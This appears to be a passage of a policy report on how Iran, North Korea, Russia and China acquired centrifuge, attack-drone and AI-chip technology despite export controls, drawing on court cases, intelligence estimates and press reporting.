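|---|---|---|---|
| How big was it? | Well over a thousand centrifuges | 2,000, in six cascades | The total was credible |
| What type? | Smooth casings, apparently aluminium | Not the P-1; rotors of an alloy containing iron | Most likely the P-2 |
| Who made it? | Nothing that settled the matter | North Koreans made every component | They had needed foreign help |
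| Was it running? | Lit displays and two operators in the recovery room | Yes, it was enriching uranium | Running, or soon could be |
| What was it for? | A small power reactor under construction nearby | Reactor fuel | Fuel, but easy to convert to bomb material |

The engineer in charge said his centrifuges were modelled on those at Almelo in the Netherlands and Rokkasho in Japan. The Almelo claim was true in a sense, because Almelo is a Urenco site and the P-2 derives from a Urenco design. He would not say whether North Korea had the machines that form thin rotor tubes, or where it got its bearings.

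He did give the plant's capacity, 8,000 separative work units a year, or four per centrifuge. Separative work units are the standard measure of how much enrichment a plant does. Hecker calculated that the plant could make up to two tonnes of reactor fuel a year or, if the operators rearranged the cascades, up to 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The new reactor needed four tonnes of fuel for a full load, about two years' output. By the IAEA's measure, 40 kilograms of highly enriched uranium is enough for one bomb, with some left over.

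The officials said that construction had started in April 2009, nineteen months earlier. That was too little time to learn to build 2,000 centrifuges. Hecker thought that North Korea had probably built and tested the system at another site first, after decades of research, buying and training. He worried that a plant of equal or greater size was already making weapons material there. American intelligence had missed the 2,000-centrifuge plant even though it stood in the middle of a complex that satellites photographed regularly.

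### Which country was quicker

Albright and Brannan (2011) judged in *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program* that, if the North Koreans had told Hecker the truth, they had done better than Iran in less time. The comparison depends on the date from which each country's work is counted.

| | Iran | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Design | P-1, with work on the P-2 from 2002 | Probably the P-2 |
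| Help from Khan | Drawings and sample parts in 1987; parts for 500 machines in the mid-1990s | Training, and about two dozen machines around 2000 |
| Industrial base | Mostly military workshops, few nuclear staff at first | Experienced reactor builders; workshops unknown |
| First dealings to a large plant | 1987 to 2007 | 1993 to 2010 |
| Exposure | Public revelation in 2002, then inspections | Tube orders by 2002; showed the plant itself in 2010 |

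North Korea took seventeen years from its first contact with Khan to build an enrichment plant, and Iran took twenty. The difference is small, and Iran suspended enrichment for more than two of its twenty years. Iran's programme also had almost no staff until 1997. It then took ten years to reach eighteen cascades in 2007, about as long as North Korea took after Khan reportedly sent it complete machines. So the evidence that North Korea learned faster is weak.

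North Korea ended up with a better centrifuge than Iran. By the Arms Control Association's ratio, 2,000 P-2 centrifuges can enrich as much uranium as 4,000 P-1s, which is more than Iran had installed by late 2007. Training may explain much of this, but North Korea also had the advantage of secrecy, since it disclosed its plant only when it was finished. From 2003 onwards, Iran built under inspection, in a plant whose layout foreign governments knew, using a centrifuge that several of them could study.

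Libya's parts orders are the clearest sign of what a buyer has to contribute. Khan's network sold Iran and Libya much the same P-1 technology. Iran had workshops, a university group and a project that survived its early failures, and it used the parts it bought as examples to copy, while Libya waited for the network to deliver a plant.

### What they still had to buy

Iran and North Korea still depended on foreign suppliers after they learned to make centrifuges, but for different goods. Hecker's list of what might still limit North Korea included maraging steel, strong aluminium alloys, ring magnets, frequency converters, bearings and vacuum equipment. Iran's P-2 contractor had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Industrial countries make these goods in specialised factories that serve many customers, and a country that wants a few thousand magnets has little reason to build a magnet industry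 if it can smuggle them in.

Spector (2016), in *Outlawing State-Sponsored Nuclear-Procurement Programs and Pursuing Recovery of Misappropriated Nuclear Goods*, finds that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group seem to have stopped sales of equipment made specifically for nuclear use. Controls pushed Iran and North Korea towards dual-use items instead. Some of these items fall just below the level at which a licence is normally required, so only a catch-all control covers them.

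Iran, for example, illegally acquired more than a thousand American-made pressure transducers, which measure gas pressure in a cascade, for its plant at Natanz. A photograph on President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad's own website, taken as he toured the plant, showed them in use. Spector complains that supplier governments saw this and did not ask for their goods back. He proposes that they do so, and that the UN and other bodies declare this kind of state-run smuggling an offence. Iran was never likely to return the transducers, but the second proposal is more useful because secret buying is often the earliest sign of a weapons programme, and governments could act sooner if the buying itself broke an international rule.

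Aluminium tube also remained in demand. Between 2007 and 2012, buyers that investigators thought were under Iranian control sought large amounts of an export-restricted type. American officials refused a licence to ship some to Malaysia, and a man in Europe then allegedly helped the buyers get round the refusal. King's College London's *Nicholas Kaiga and transhipment of aluminium tubes* (2014) describes how the authorities substituted harmless goods and arrested him. The refusal alone did not end the attempt, but it meant that continuing required breaking the law.

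Both countries used front companies, false papers and roundabout shipping routes, and North Korea also moved goods in diplomatic pouches. The UN banned sales of dual-use nuclear goods to North Korea from 2006 and to Iran from 2008 to 2015. Many goods came from or through China. Chinese officials blamed the size of their country's economy for their failure to stop the trade, but Spector says they may also have knowingly ignored it.

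There is less public evidence on machine tools than on materials and instruments. This gap matters because a rotor-forming machine can keep making rotors after any one shipment of tube has been used up.

### Where the programmes stand

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites for twelve days, and the United States also struck three of them. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged every enrichment plant that inspectors knew well. Iran had declared another plant at Isfahan on 12 June, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still did not know in November 2026 exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

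Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025. The two sides agreed new inspection arrangements in Cairo that September, but Iran declared them void on 20 November, according to the agency's latest report, reproduced in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) on the Iranian news site Tabnak. A new war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear facilities. Inspectors got into the Bushehr power station that September but nowhere else. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council the same month.

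Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the first strikes. It contains roughly 264 kilograms of uranium-235, ten times the IAEA's measure for a first bomb. Iran had already done about 99 per cent of the separative work needed to reach the 90 per cent usual for weapons, so even a few surviving centrifuges would be important. The IAEA can't account for the material and has said that it cannot rule out diversion to other uses, which is different from having evidence of it. Iran denies wanting a bomb.

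Bombing a centrifuge plant does less lasting harm if the country knows how to build another. Iran has people who have made several generations of centrifuges, so it does not need Khan's network to start again. It still needs workshops, materials and imported instruments, and outsiders do not know how much of this it has left.

North Korea has had no inspectors since 2009 and is expanding its enrichment capacity. The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* reports that in August 2026 the IAEA identified a second enrichment building at Yongbyon from satellite images and North Korean press photographs. The building has room for up to 28 cascades. If they are the size of the ones Hecker's hosts described, it could hold more than 9,000 centrifuges, over four times as many as the 2010 plant. An annex at Kangson, near Pyongyang, appears to have started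 operating in January.

North Korea is also expanding the original Yongbyon plant, and the exterior of the extension was complete by late October, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). A South Korean minister said in 2025 that the North was running four enrichment plants. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) names three locations, Yongbyon, Kangson and Kusong, which may fit his count, since one location can hold several plants. Satellite images of the buildings cannot show how many of the centrifuges inside work or how much of the material for them North Korea still has to import.

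## Russia: buying a drone production line from Iran

In 2022 Iran, which had earlier bought centrifuge parts on the black market, became a supplier to Russia. When Russia invaded Ukraine that February, it had a huge arms industry but few long-range attack drones. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia’s drone pipeline* (2026), Moscow had invested in missiles and saw drones mainly as reconnaissance tools. Iran had a cheap attack drone, the Shahed-136, and needed money after years of sanctions.

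The Shahed-136 is a small, slow drone that flies into its target and explodes. Iran first sold Russia finished drones, and Ukraine shot one down for the first time in September 2022. Two months later, Iran agreed to help Russia make its own version, which Russia calls the Geran-2.

### The contract

Most of the public detail comes from files that a hacking group leaked in February 2024. They came from Sahara Thunder, a Tehran company that fronted for Iran's defence ministry in the sale. *Airborne Axis* (2025), a study by the American non-profit C4ADS, compared the files with flight records, company registers and drone wreckage, and found that these supported the main story. It does not vouch for the files and could not establish who was behind the leak.

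The Russian buyer was Alabuga, a state-owned company that runs an industrial zone in Tatarstan, more than 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Its engineers toured Iranian drone factories for ten days in November 2022 and reached a deal worth 108.5 billion roubles, or about $1.75 billion. Sahara Thunder would supply 6,000 drone kits, blueprints and software for the main components, and 600,000 hours of training, half of it in Iran and half at Alabuga. The aim was to build a factory that could make 2,400 drones a year, with at least 90 per cent of production in Russia, and to produce 6,000 drones within two and a half years.

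Iran first asked for $375,000 a drone and settled for $193,000 on an order of 6,000, according to the Ukrainian defence outlet Militarnyi. Iran has put its own production cost at $30,000 to $50,000 a drone. At the agreed price, the kits came to about $1.16 billion, so roughly a third of the money went on other things, mostly what Russia needed to manage without Iran later. That share was probably higher, because C4ADS thinks the price of each kit already included some training and licensing.

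Alabuga made some payments through a company in the United Arab Emirates and others in gold. One handwritten form records a payment of 1.8 tonnes of gold, worth $104 million. Alabuga had already been making drones for a year when the United States imposed sanctions on Sahara Thunder in April 2024. Sahara Thunder then changed its name and later went into liquidation.

### From kits to airframes

Russian specialists in aircraft, electronics, engines and software trained in Iran before production began, according to WikIran's *Game of Drones* (2024). *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (Bermudez, Cha and Jun, 2026) describes how the work was then supposed to move to Russia. Iran would deliver the first 600 drones complete. Alabuga would make the airframes for about 1,300 more, and both the airframes and the major components for the last 4,000.

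The factory took over two large buildings that were already under construction, next to a technical college that could provide workers. It began supplying the Russian army in April 2023, about five months after the deal. Wreckage found in Ukraine shows that the design diverged from the Iranian original. C4ADS describes three series, of which the first was almost an exact copy and the third differed most in its internal parts.

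*Russia built a massive drone factory to pump out Iranian-designed drones*, a CNN report by Cotovio, Vandoorne and colleagues, says analysts and intelligence officials believed that 90 per cent of the production stages took place in Russia by mid-2025. That matches the target in the contract, but a stage counts as Russian even if it consists of soldering imported chips onto a circuit board. Timur Shagivaleev, who runs Alabuga, called it "a complete facility" where aluminium bars become engines and chips become electronics, but he didn't say where the chips came from.

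Local production made the drones much cheaper. A Ukrainian intelligence source told CNN that Russia paid an average of $200,000 per drone in 2022 and about $70,000 in 2025. Both figures are estimates by the other side in the war. Alabuga's leaked plan had projected a lower price, about $48,800, once production was fully Russian, according to The War Zone's *What Does A Shahed-136 Really Cost?*.

### How many drones

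One way outsiders estimate Alabuga's output is from the number of drones Russia launches. *Alabuga's Production Rate of Shahed 136 Drones* (Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso, 2024) takes the launches reported by Ukraine's air force, subtracts the drones that came straight from Iran, and assumes that Russia launches everything Alabuga makes. This method misses any drones in storage, and it has become less reliable since the summer of 2024, when Russia began mixing in decoys made of plywood and foam.

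The press usually repeats production figures from Ukrainian military intelligence without explaining how the agency got them. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia ramps up production of Shahed drones, decoys at Tatarstan plant* gives figures for 2023 and 2024. Aris (2026), in *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month to outrun Ukraine's interceptors*, gives a recent monthly rate, and Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's high-security economic zone* (2026) gives the plan for 2026.

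| Period | Attack drones | Source and method |
|---|---|---|
| April–December 2023 | About 2,900, including 600 from Iran | Albright and colleagues, launch counts |
| 2023 | 2,738 | Ukrainian intelligence, in Kyiv Independent |
| January–August 2024 | About 3,550 | Albright and colleagues, launch counts |
| January–September 2024 | 5,760 | Ukrainian intelligence, in Kyiv Independent |
| Mid-2025 | More than 5,500 a month, perhaps including decoys | Ukrainian intelligence, in Cotovio and colleagues |
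| August 2026 | About 3,000 a month, all jet-powered | Ukrainian intelligence, in Aris |
| 2026 (plan for all of Russia) | 60,000, plus 50,000 decoys | Ukrainian intelligence, in Ukrainska Pravda |

The two methods agree well for 2023. They differ by about a thousand drones for the first nine months of 2024, and Russia may have been storing those drones. By either count, Alabuga had made its 6,000 drones about a year early. Euromaidan Press (2025) cites an estimate of more than 10,000 for the whole of 2024.

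The mid-2025 figure of 5,500 a month looks too high for attack drones alone. Shagivaleev said that summer that Alabuga was making nine times as many Gerans as originally planned (RNZ, 2025). The contract averaged 200 a month, so he was claiming about 1,800, and he had no reason to understate output. If a little over half of the 5,500 were attack drones, as in the 2026 plan, that would be about 3,000 a month. Báo Mới's *Nga có thể tăng gần 80% sản lượng UAV tự sát Geran*, drawing on Politico, gives a Ukrainian estimate of just over 36,000 for 2026, which is also about 3,000 a month. Alabuga was probably making between 2,000 and 3,000 attack drones a month in mid-2025.

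Launches have since risen, reaching 6,583 drones of this family in April 2026, including 4,335 armed drones from Alabuga, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*. Production estimates for the newest models are harder to believe. Ukrainian intelligence estimated that Russia was making about 3,000 jet-powered drones a month in August 2026, but Russia fired only 530 that month. Either Russia was building a large stockpile or the estimate was too high.

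### What Russia changed

Ukrainian officials told CNN that Russia had given the drone better communications, longer-lasting batteries and a much larger warhead. Early Shaheds could not change course after launch. Straight Arrow News' *Russia ramps up production on drones designed by Iran* reports that one Ukraine recovered more recently had a camera, an onboard AI computer and a radio link that let an operator steer it. Its anti-jamming equipment was Iranian, so Russia was still getting some help.

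The biggest change was the jet engine, which lets the newer Gerans outrun most of the cheap interceptors Ukraine had used against the Geran-2. This idea also came from Iran. When Alabuga's managers visited in April 2023, the Iranians showed them a jet-powered version, and the visitors noted they could build it on the same assembly lines. Russia has since developed the Geran-4 and Geran-5 and stopped making the Geran-3.

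Iran lost control of the drone design after selling it to Russia. A Western intelligence official told CNN that Russia's upgrades had surprised the Iranians and that they complained of missed payments, though CNN could not verify this. Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* reports that Russia now sends improved versions of the drone back to Iran.

### Parts from America and China

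The drones still contain many foreign parts. In *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology*, an opinion piece based on examinations of wreckage, Shumlianskyi reports that American manufacturers made 76 of the 98 foreign components identified in a Geran-4 and 81 of the 115 in a Geran-5. Some of the parts dated from late 2025 or early 2026, so Russia was not just using up old stock.

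In the older Geran-2, by contrast, Chinese parts made up 65 per cent of the foreign electronics by May 2026. Russia seems to replace Western parts gradually as a design matures, then to depend on them again when it introduces a new one. These counts give a cheap power component the same weight as a processor and don't show which parts would be hardest to replace.

Some American chips reach Alabuga inside Chinese products. The Geran-4 and Geran-5 use flight computers that a manufacturer in China builds specially for Alabuga, with Western components on the boards. An export control on these chips works only if it stops their sale to the Chinese manufacturer, which may have many other customers.

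Engines described as Russian may still depend on Chinese parts. The Bulgarian site OFFNews reports that Russian engines have replaced Chinese ones in the Geran-4, while Shumlianskyi says that Alabuga assembles them from Chinese parts. Both can be right if OFFNews counts engines assembled in Russia as Russian. Russia also plans to make more carbon fibre for airframes, but analysts at the Institute for the Study of War say that China supplied 46 tonnes of the raw material early in 2026, according to UNIAN. They had earlier concluded that Russia could not keep up its rate of production without Chinese parts, according to Ukrinform's *ISW says Russia cannot maintain Shahed drone production pace without Chinese components*.

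### The priority list

In 2022 a coalition led by the EU, the United States, Britain and Japan restricted exports to Russia. The most important goods are on a Common High Priority list, which has 50 types of product in six tiers, from missile electronics to precision machine tools (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*). The shared list helps exporters and customs officers in every member country know what to look for, but it does not bind sellers elsewhere, and Russia moved most of its orders to China. Bloomberg's sources said that China provided almost 90 per cent of Russia's restricted technology, up from 80 per cent a year earlier (Digi24, *China restricționează livrările către Rusia de motoare pentru drone Shahed*).

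Russia paid more as a result. A Bank of Finland study found that prices of controlled Chinese goods sold to Russia rose 87 per cent between 2021 and 2024. *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (Moscow Times, 2025) compares this with a 9 per cent rise for similar goods sold to other countries, while Fortune (2025) describes the 9 per cent as the rise in prices Russia paid suppliers outside China. On either reading, Chinese sellers charged Russia a large premium. The value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose 76 per cent while the quantity fell 13 per cent, so the average price roughly doubled.

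*From sanctions to price surges* concludes that sanctions have limited Russia's access to the goods, but Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, found that countries outside the coalition had fully replaced the lost supply of two thirds of strategic products. According to the KSE Institute in Kyiv, the premium that Russia paid for priority goods across all its suppliers stayed below 50 per cent for most of the war and fell in 2025. Russia could afford a premium of that size for a drone whose cost fell by almost two thirds in three years. The institute states its conclusion in the title of Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), *Export Controls Have Reduced but Not Eliminated Russia's Access to War-Critical Technology*.

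Rerouting through third countries, the method Khan's suppliers used in Dubai, seems to matter less than direct sales from China. The KSE Institute found little sign of large-scale diversion through Russia's customs union, though the diversion it did find often went through Kazakhstan. Hong Kong's share of Russia's processor and chip imports has been rising, which may be how coalition-made products still reach Russia. *A game of cat and mouse*, a study by the Warsaw institute OSW, found that governments outside the coalition typically tightened controls on these routes only when sanctioning countries pressed them.

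There is less evidence of delay. Albright and colleagues estimated that Alabuga's output dipped from about 410 drones a month in early 2024 to 371 between May and July. They listed a shortage of imported parts as one possible cause, along with stockpiling, lower demand and trouble at the plant. In August launches jumped to 790, though some of the drones may have been decoys. If sanctions caused the dip, they slowed production slightly for a few months.

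Since 18 November 2026, China has required its exporters to have a licence to sell certain drone engines, radio transmitters and other parts abroad, according to the Kyiv Independent's *China tightens export controls on components for Russian drones*. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said the rules cover "only part of what matters for Russian weapons, but it is a start". The rules could do more than the Western list because they apply to the companies that supply Alabuga. But China can still grant licences, and Ukraine also buys Chinese drone parts.

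### Why it went so fast

Alabuga needed about 21 months from the agreement to make 6,000 drones, while Iran needed about twelve years from its first centrifuge drawings to a successful test. Russia's greater capacity to absorb foreign technology might explain the difference, since it had far more industry and engineers than any of Khan's customers.

Some of the evidence supports this. Albright and colleagues attribute part of the increase to other Russian companies that took over components such as warheads and anti-jamming units. Libya had no such companies. Russia could also afford to expand well beyond the contract. Bermudez and colleagues count up to 116 buildings in the complex, compared with two under construction in 2021.

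But Russian industry was weak in just the areas the drone needed. A Russian television report boasted that nobody else in the country mass-produced two-stroke engines like Alabuga's, and most of the electronics came from abroad. Much of the workforce was also inexperienced. Ukrainska Pravda describes students who start on the production line in their first year, alongside young women recruited abroad, many of whom expected other work. Since the factory can use first-year students for assembly, it is not relying heavily on Russia's engineering tradition.

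The Shahed was also much easier to make than centrifuges. A few bad centrifuges can disrupt a whole cascade, but a faulty drone doesn't stop the others from working. Russia could tolerate losing most of its drones, and Ukraine did stop about 86 per cent of them between April 2023 and August 2024. Iran developed the Shahed under sanctions and made it for a fraction of what Russia paid, which is the best evidence that it doesn't require a strong industrial base.

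The Iranian government also supported the sale. It opened its factories, handed over the software and promised instructors, which was far more help than Iran ever got from Khan. Russia had both this help and a simple drone to build, so the Alabuga deal doesn't show how much each contributed. Together they probably explain the quick start better than Russian industry does. A poorer country with the same contract might have had its first drones almost as soon, but it would have struggled to get far beyond the 2,400 a year that Iran had agreed to help build.

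## China: smuggled AI chips and the attempt to replace the machines that make them

China makes many of the electronic parts in Russia's drones, but its own AI companies still want foreign AI accelerators, which are chips built to train and run large AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones, including the H100, the H200 and the newer Blackwell generation. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful types to China, and for most of that time it has normally refused to grant one.

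AI accelerators are commercial products, but American officials restrict them because an army could use the same chips that a chatbot company does. Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, said that one smuggled batch could help to design weapons, operate drones and analyse intelligence, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Prosecutors did not say what the buyers had done with the chips. Centrifuge rotors have few innocent uses, but most smuggled accelerators probably go to ordinary civilian companies, so the chip controls are an attempt to slow down a whole industry.

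Governments also think chips are easier to control than the other things an AI developer needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons that recur in the policy literature: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, a seller can deny someone a chip, and officials can count calculations. But the paper points out that export controls also assume somebody can check who has the chips after the sale, and provide no way to do so.

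Nvidia designs its chips but has them made by foundries, companies that manufacture chips to other firms' designs. Its main foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. The most advanced foundries print their finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands sells. This makes EUV lithography a chokepoint, an input with few suppliers and no ready substitute.

Chinese buyers have tried to get around the controls on finished chips, foundry services and EUV machines. Finished chips can be used immediately but don't give China the ability to make more. A foundry can provide a steady supply for as long as it keeps taking orders. A working EUV machine would let China print advanced chips itself, but it is by far the hardest of the three to get.

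### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send the company's servers to China without a licence: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker who worked for the company as a contractor. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

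The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the allegations. Liaw and Chang had a company in Southeast Asia order the servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to the buyer, which had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent on to China. The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of April and May 2025, but the press release doesn't specify how much of the rest did.

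Super Micro's compliance staff wanted to see the servers, so the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. The company's auditors counted 2,107 servers there in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The Commerce Department sent its own inspector that December. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing for the visit by using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

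Iraq bought Matrix Churchill to have an exporter that wouldn't question its orders. If the charges are true, senior people in Super Micro's sales department were already deceiving their colleagues to sell more, so the Chinese customers didn't need to buy the company.

Sun pleaded guilty in the autumn of 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* gave Liaw's trial date as 2 November 2026, but EconoTimes later reported that he was due in court on 3 May 2027. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but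 a jury would still have to decide what Liaw knew about it.

Tom's Hardware also relays a report that the servers went through a Thai company to Alibaba, one of China's biggest technology firms. Alibaba denies receiving them.

### Earthmade and other prosecutions

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in California. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China in 2023 and 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, the alleged customers included the Chinese government.

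Lui allegedly told American manufacturers that the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, where the United States did not then require a licence, and sent them on to China from there. Khan's suppliers used Dubai in the same way.

The cases differ a good deal in how far they have got:

| Case | What prosecutors say | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion ordered, at least $510 million diverted | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one fugitive |
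| Earthmade | More than $300 million shipped in 2023 and 2024 | Owner charged in October 2026 |
| Hao Global, Texas | Chips worth $160 million, October 2024 to May 2025 | Owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty |
| Thai purchasers | 750 servers ordered for about $170 million, 600 of them with controlled chips | Three people charged |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chip entered China | Nine people indicted in August 2026 |

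The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two US Citizens Charged* describes an October 2023 order that named companies in Thailand as the buyers. In Hsu's case, KEDT reports that the front company, Hao Global, had almost no assets, yet received more than $50 million by wire transfer from companies and individuals with links to China. Ganjei called Hsu's conviction the first in an AI diversion case. It came more than three years after the controls began.

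### How many chips got through

The prosecutions don't show how many chips were smuggled in total, because they cover only the people who got caught. In the most careful public estimate, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They used a statistical model that extrapolates from cases in the press and allows for some of the reports being wrong.

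Grunewald and Fist had other supporting evidence. Six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling, including a single order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. The two also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Taken at face value, the listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several resellers can advertise the same chips, and a seller can advertise chips he does not yet have.

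They write at one point that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, although their model's range starts at 10,000. But a total near the bottom of that range looks less likely since the Earthmade charges. In one order, Lui allegedly paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers with H100s, according to NDTV Profit, or roughly $281,000 each. Such a server normally holds eight accelerators. At that price, $300 million would buy about 8,500 chips, so one small company would have moved nearly as many chips in two years as the low end of the range.

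Much larger claims appeared in November 2026. Business Today's *Three affairs, one resignation* reports an allegation that a Shanghai company, Century Litong, helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth $7.5 billion, into China. Nobody has proved this in court. The office of Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, has cited reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

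The price of smuggled chips may be better evidence than any of the counts. Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 smuggled chips did not cost much more in China than legal ones in the United States, and that they arrived within weeks. Russia, by contrast, has paid Chinese sellers a large premium for restricted goods. If Chinese buyers paid hardly any premium, smugglers can't have found the work very difficult or risky.

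### Dies that TSMC made for Huawei

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, designs accelerators called Ascend that compete with Nvidia's. American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found that TSMC had made the main die (the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits) in one of the Ascend accelerators.

TSMC had taken the order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and stopped supplying it after noticing that the design matched Huawei's. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei. The United States put Sophgo on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, in January 2025. Officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that Huawei had obtained more than two million dies this way. Huawei's later accelerator uses two dies, so that was enough for about a million accelerators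 before assembly losses.

Like SCOPE, the Malaysian factory that supplied Libya, TSMC was working from a customer's drawings. But TSMC could tell much more about what it was making than SCOPE's machinists could, because people who make large AI accelerators can recognise one from its size and layout.

The United States responded by making foundries responsible for finding out. Three months after the discovery, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Under the rule, a foundry must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted accelerator unless the US government trusts the designer or approved evidence shows that the chip is something else. A new rule in November 2026 removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption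 for designers in China and certain other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Controls on foundries are more likely to work than controls on finished chips, because BIS has to watch only a handful of advanced foundries, each with a great deal to lose, rather than resellers all over the world. But the rule came too late to recover the dies, and a single undetected customer had already ordered more computing power than smugglers probably moved that year.

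### The prototype in Shenzhen

China's own foundry, SMIC, makes Ascend chips without EUV machines, which ASML has never had permission to sell to China. SMIC uses the previous generation of lithography equipment, which prints with light of a longer wavelength, so it has to expose the finest layers several times. This adds steps and wastes more chips.

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. It filled most of a factory floor. Former ASML engineers had worked on it, some under false names, and the team had taken parts from older ASML machines bought second-hand. The prototype could generate extreme-ultraviolet light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. These details come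 from unnamed sources, and outsiders have not inspected the machine.

Generating the light is a real achievement. An EUV machine makes it by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin, and has to guide it with mirrors in a vacuum because air and glass absorb it. The mirrors have to be almost perfectly smooth, and ASML gets them from the German company Zeiss. Reuters' sources described optics as one of the main things the Chinese team had yet to master.

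Hired experts should be more useful in Shenzhen than they were in Baghdad, because China has a large chip industry and thousands of engineers who can learn from them. Even so, ASML took about eighteen years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to chips on sale in 2019. China can go faster because it knows that the method works and can examine machines that use it. But second-hand parts can equip only a prototype, not a production line, and a foundry needs machines that print accurately all day for years.

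### Smuggling, licensed sales and home production

Smuggled chips were a useful but probably not the main part of China's supply in 2024. Grunewald and Fist estimate that they provided between 1 and 40 per cent of the computing power China acquired that year for training AI models, with a median of 10 per cent. The median for running finished models was 6 per cent. The rest came from Huawei's chips and the H20, a weaker accelerator that Nvidia could then legally sell to China. Chinese firms can also rent chips in data centres abroad.

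The available figures cover different years and chips of very different quality, so they can only be compared roughly:

| Source of chips | Number | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling, 2024 | About 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | Model by Grunewald and Fist |
| Huawei's production, 2025 | 200,000 at most | A US export control official's forecast to Congress |
| Huawei accelerators using TSMC's dies | Up to a million | Calculated from officials' estimate of the dies |
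| American licences for China, to May 2026 | Nearly 880,000 approved, none shipped | Commerce Department records |

The last figure comes from records that a House committee chairman released, which *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for the technology company Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. If Nvidia and its rival AMD had delivered all the approved chips, China would have received over six times as many as smugglers probably brought in during 2024. Washington's licensing decisions can therefore matter more than how well it catches smugglers.

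Smuggling still matters despite the licences. They have not covered Blackwell chips, which smugglers sell, and they don't help a buyer the United States refuses to supply. Business Today reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close links to China's army and is on the American blacklist, bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier in October 2026.

### Whether the controls help China's chipmakers

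Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that the controls hurt American companies rather than Chinese ones. SHINE's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* quotes him in May 2025 saying that they gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent in about four years. The Chinese government also says the controls have strengthened its industry.

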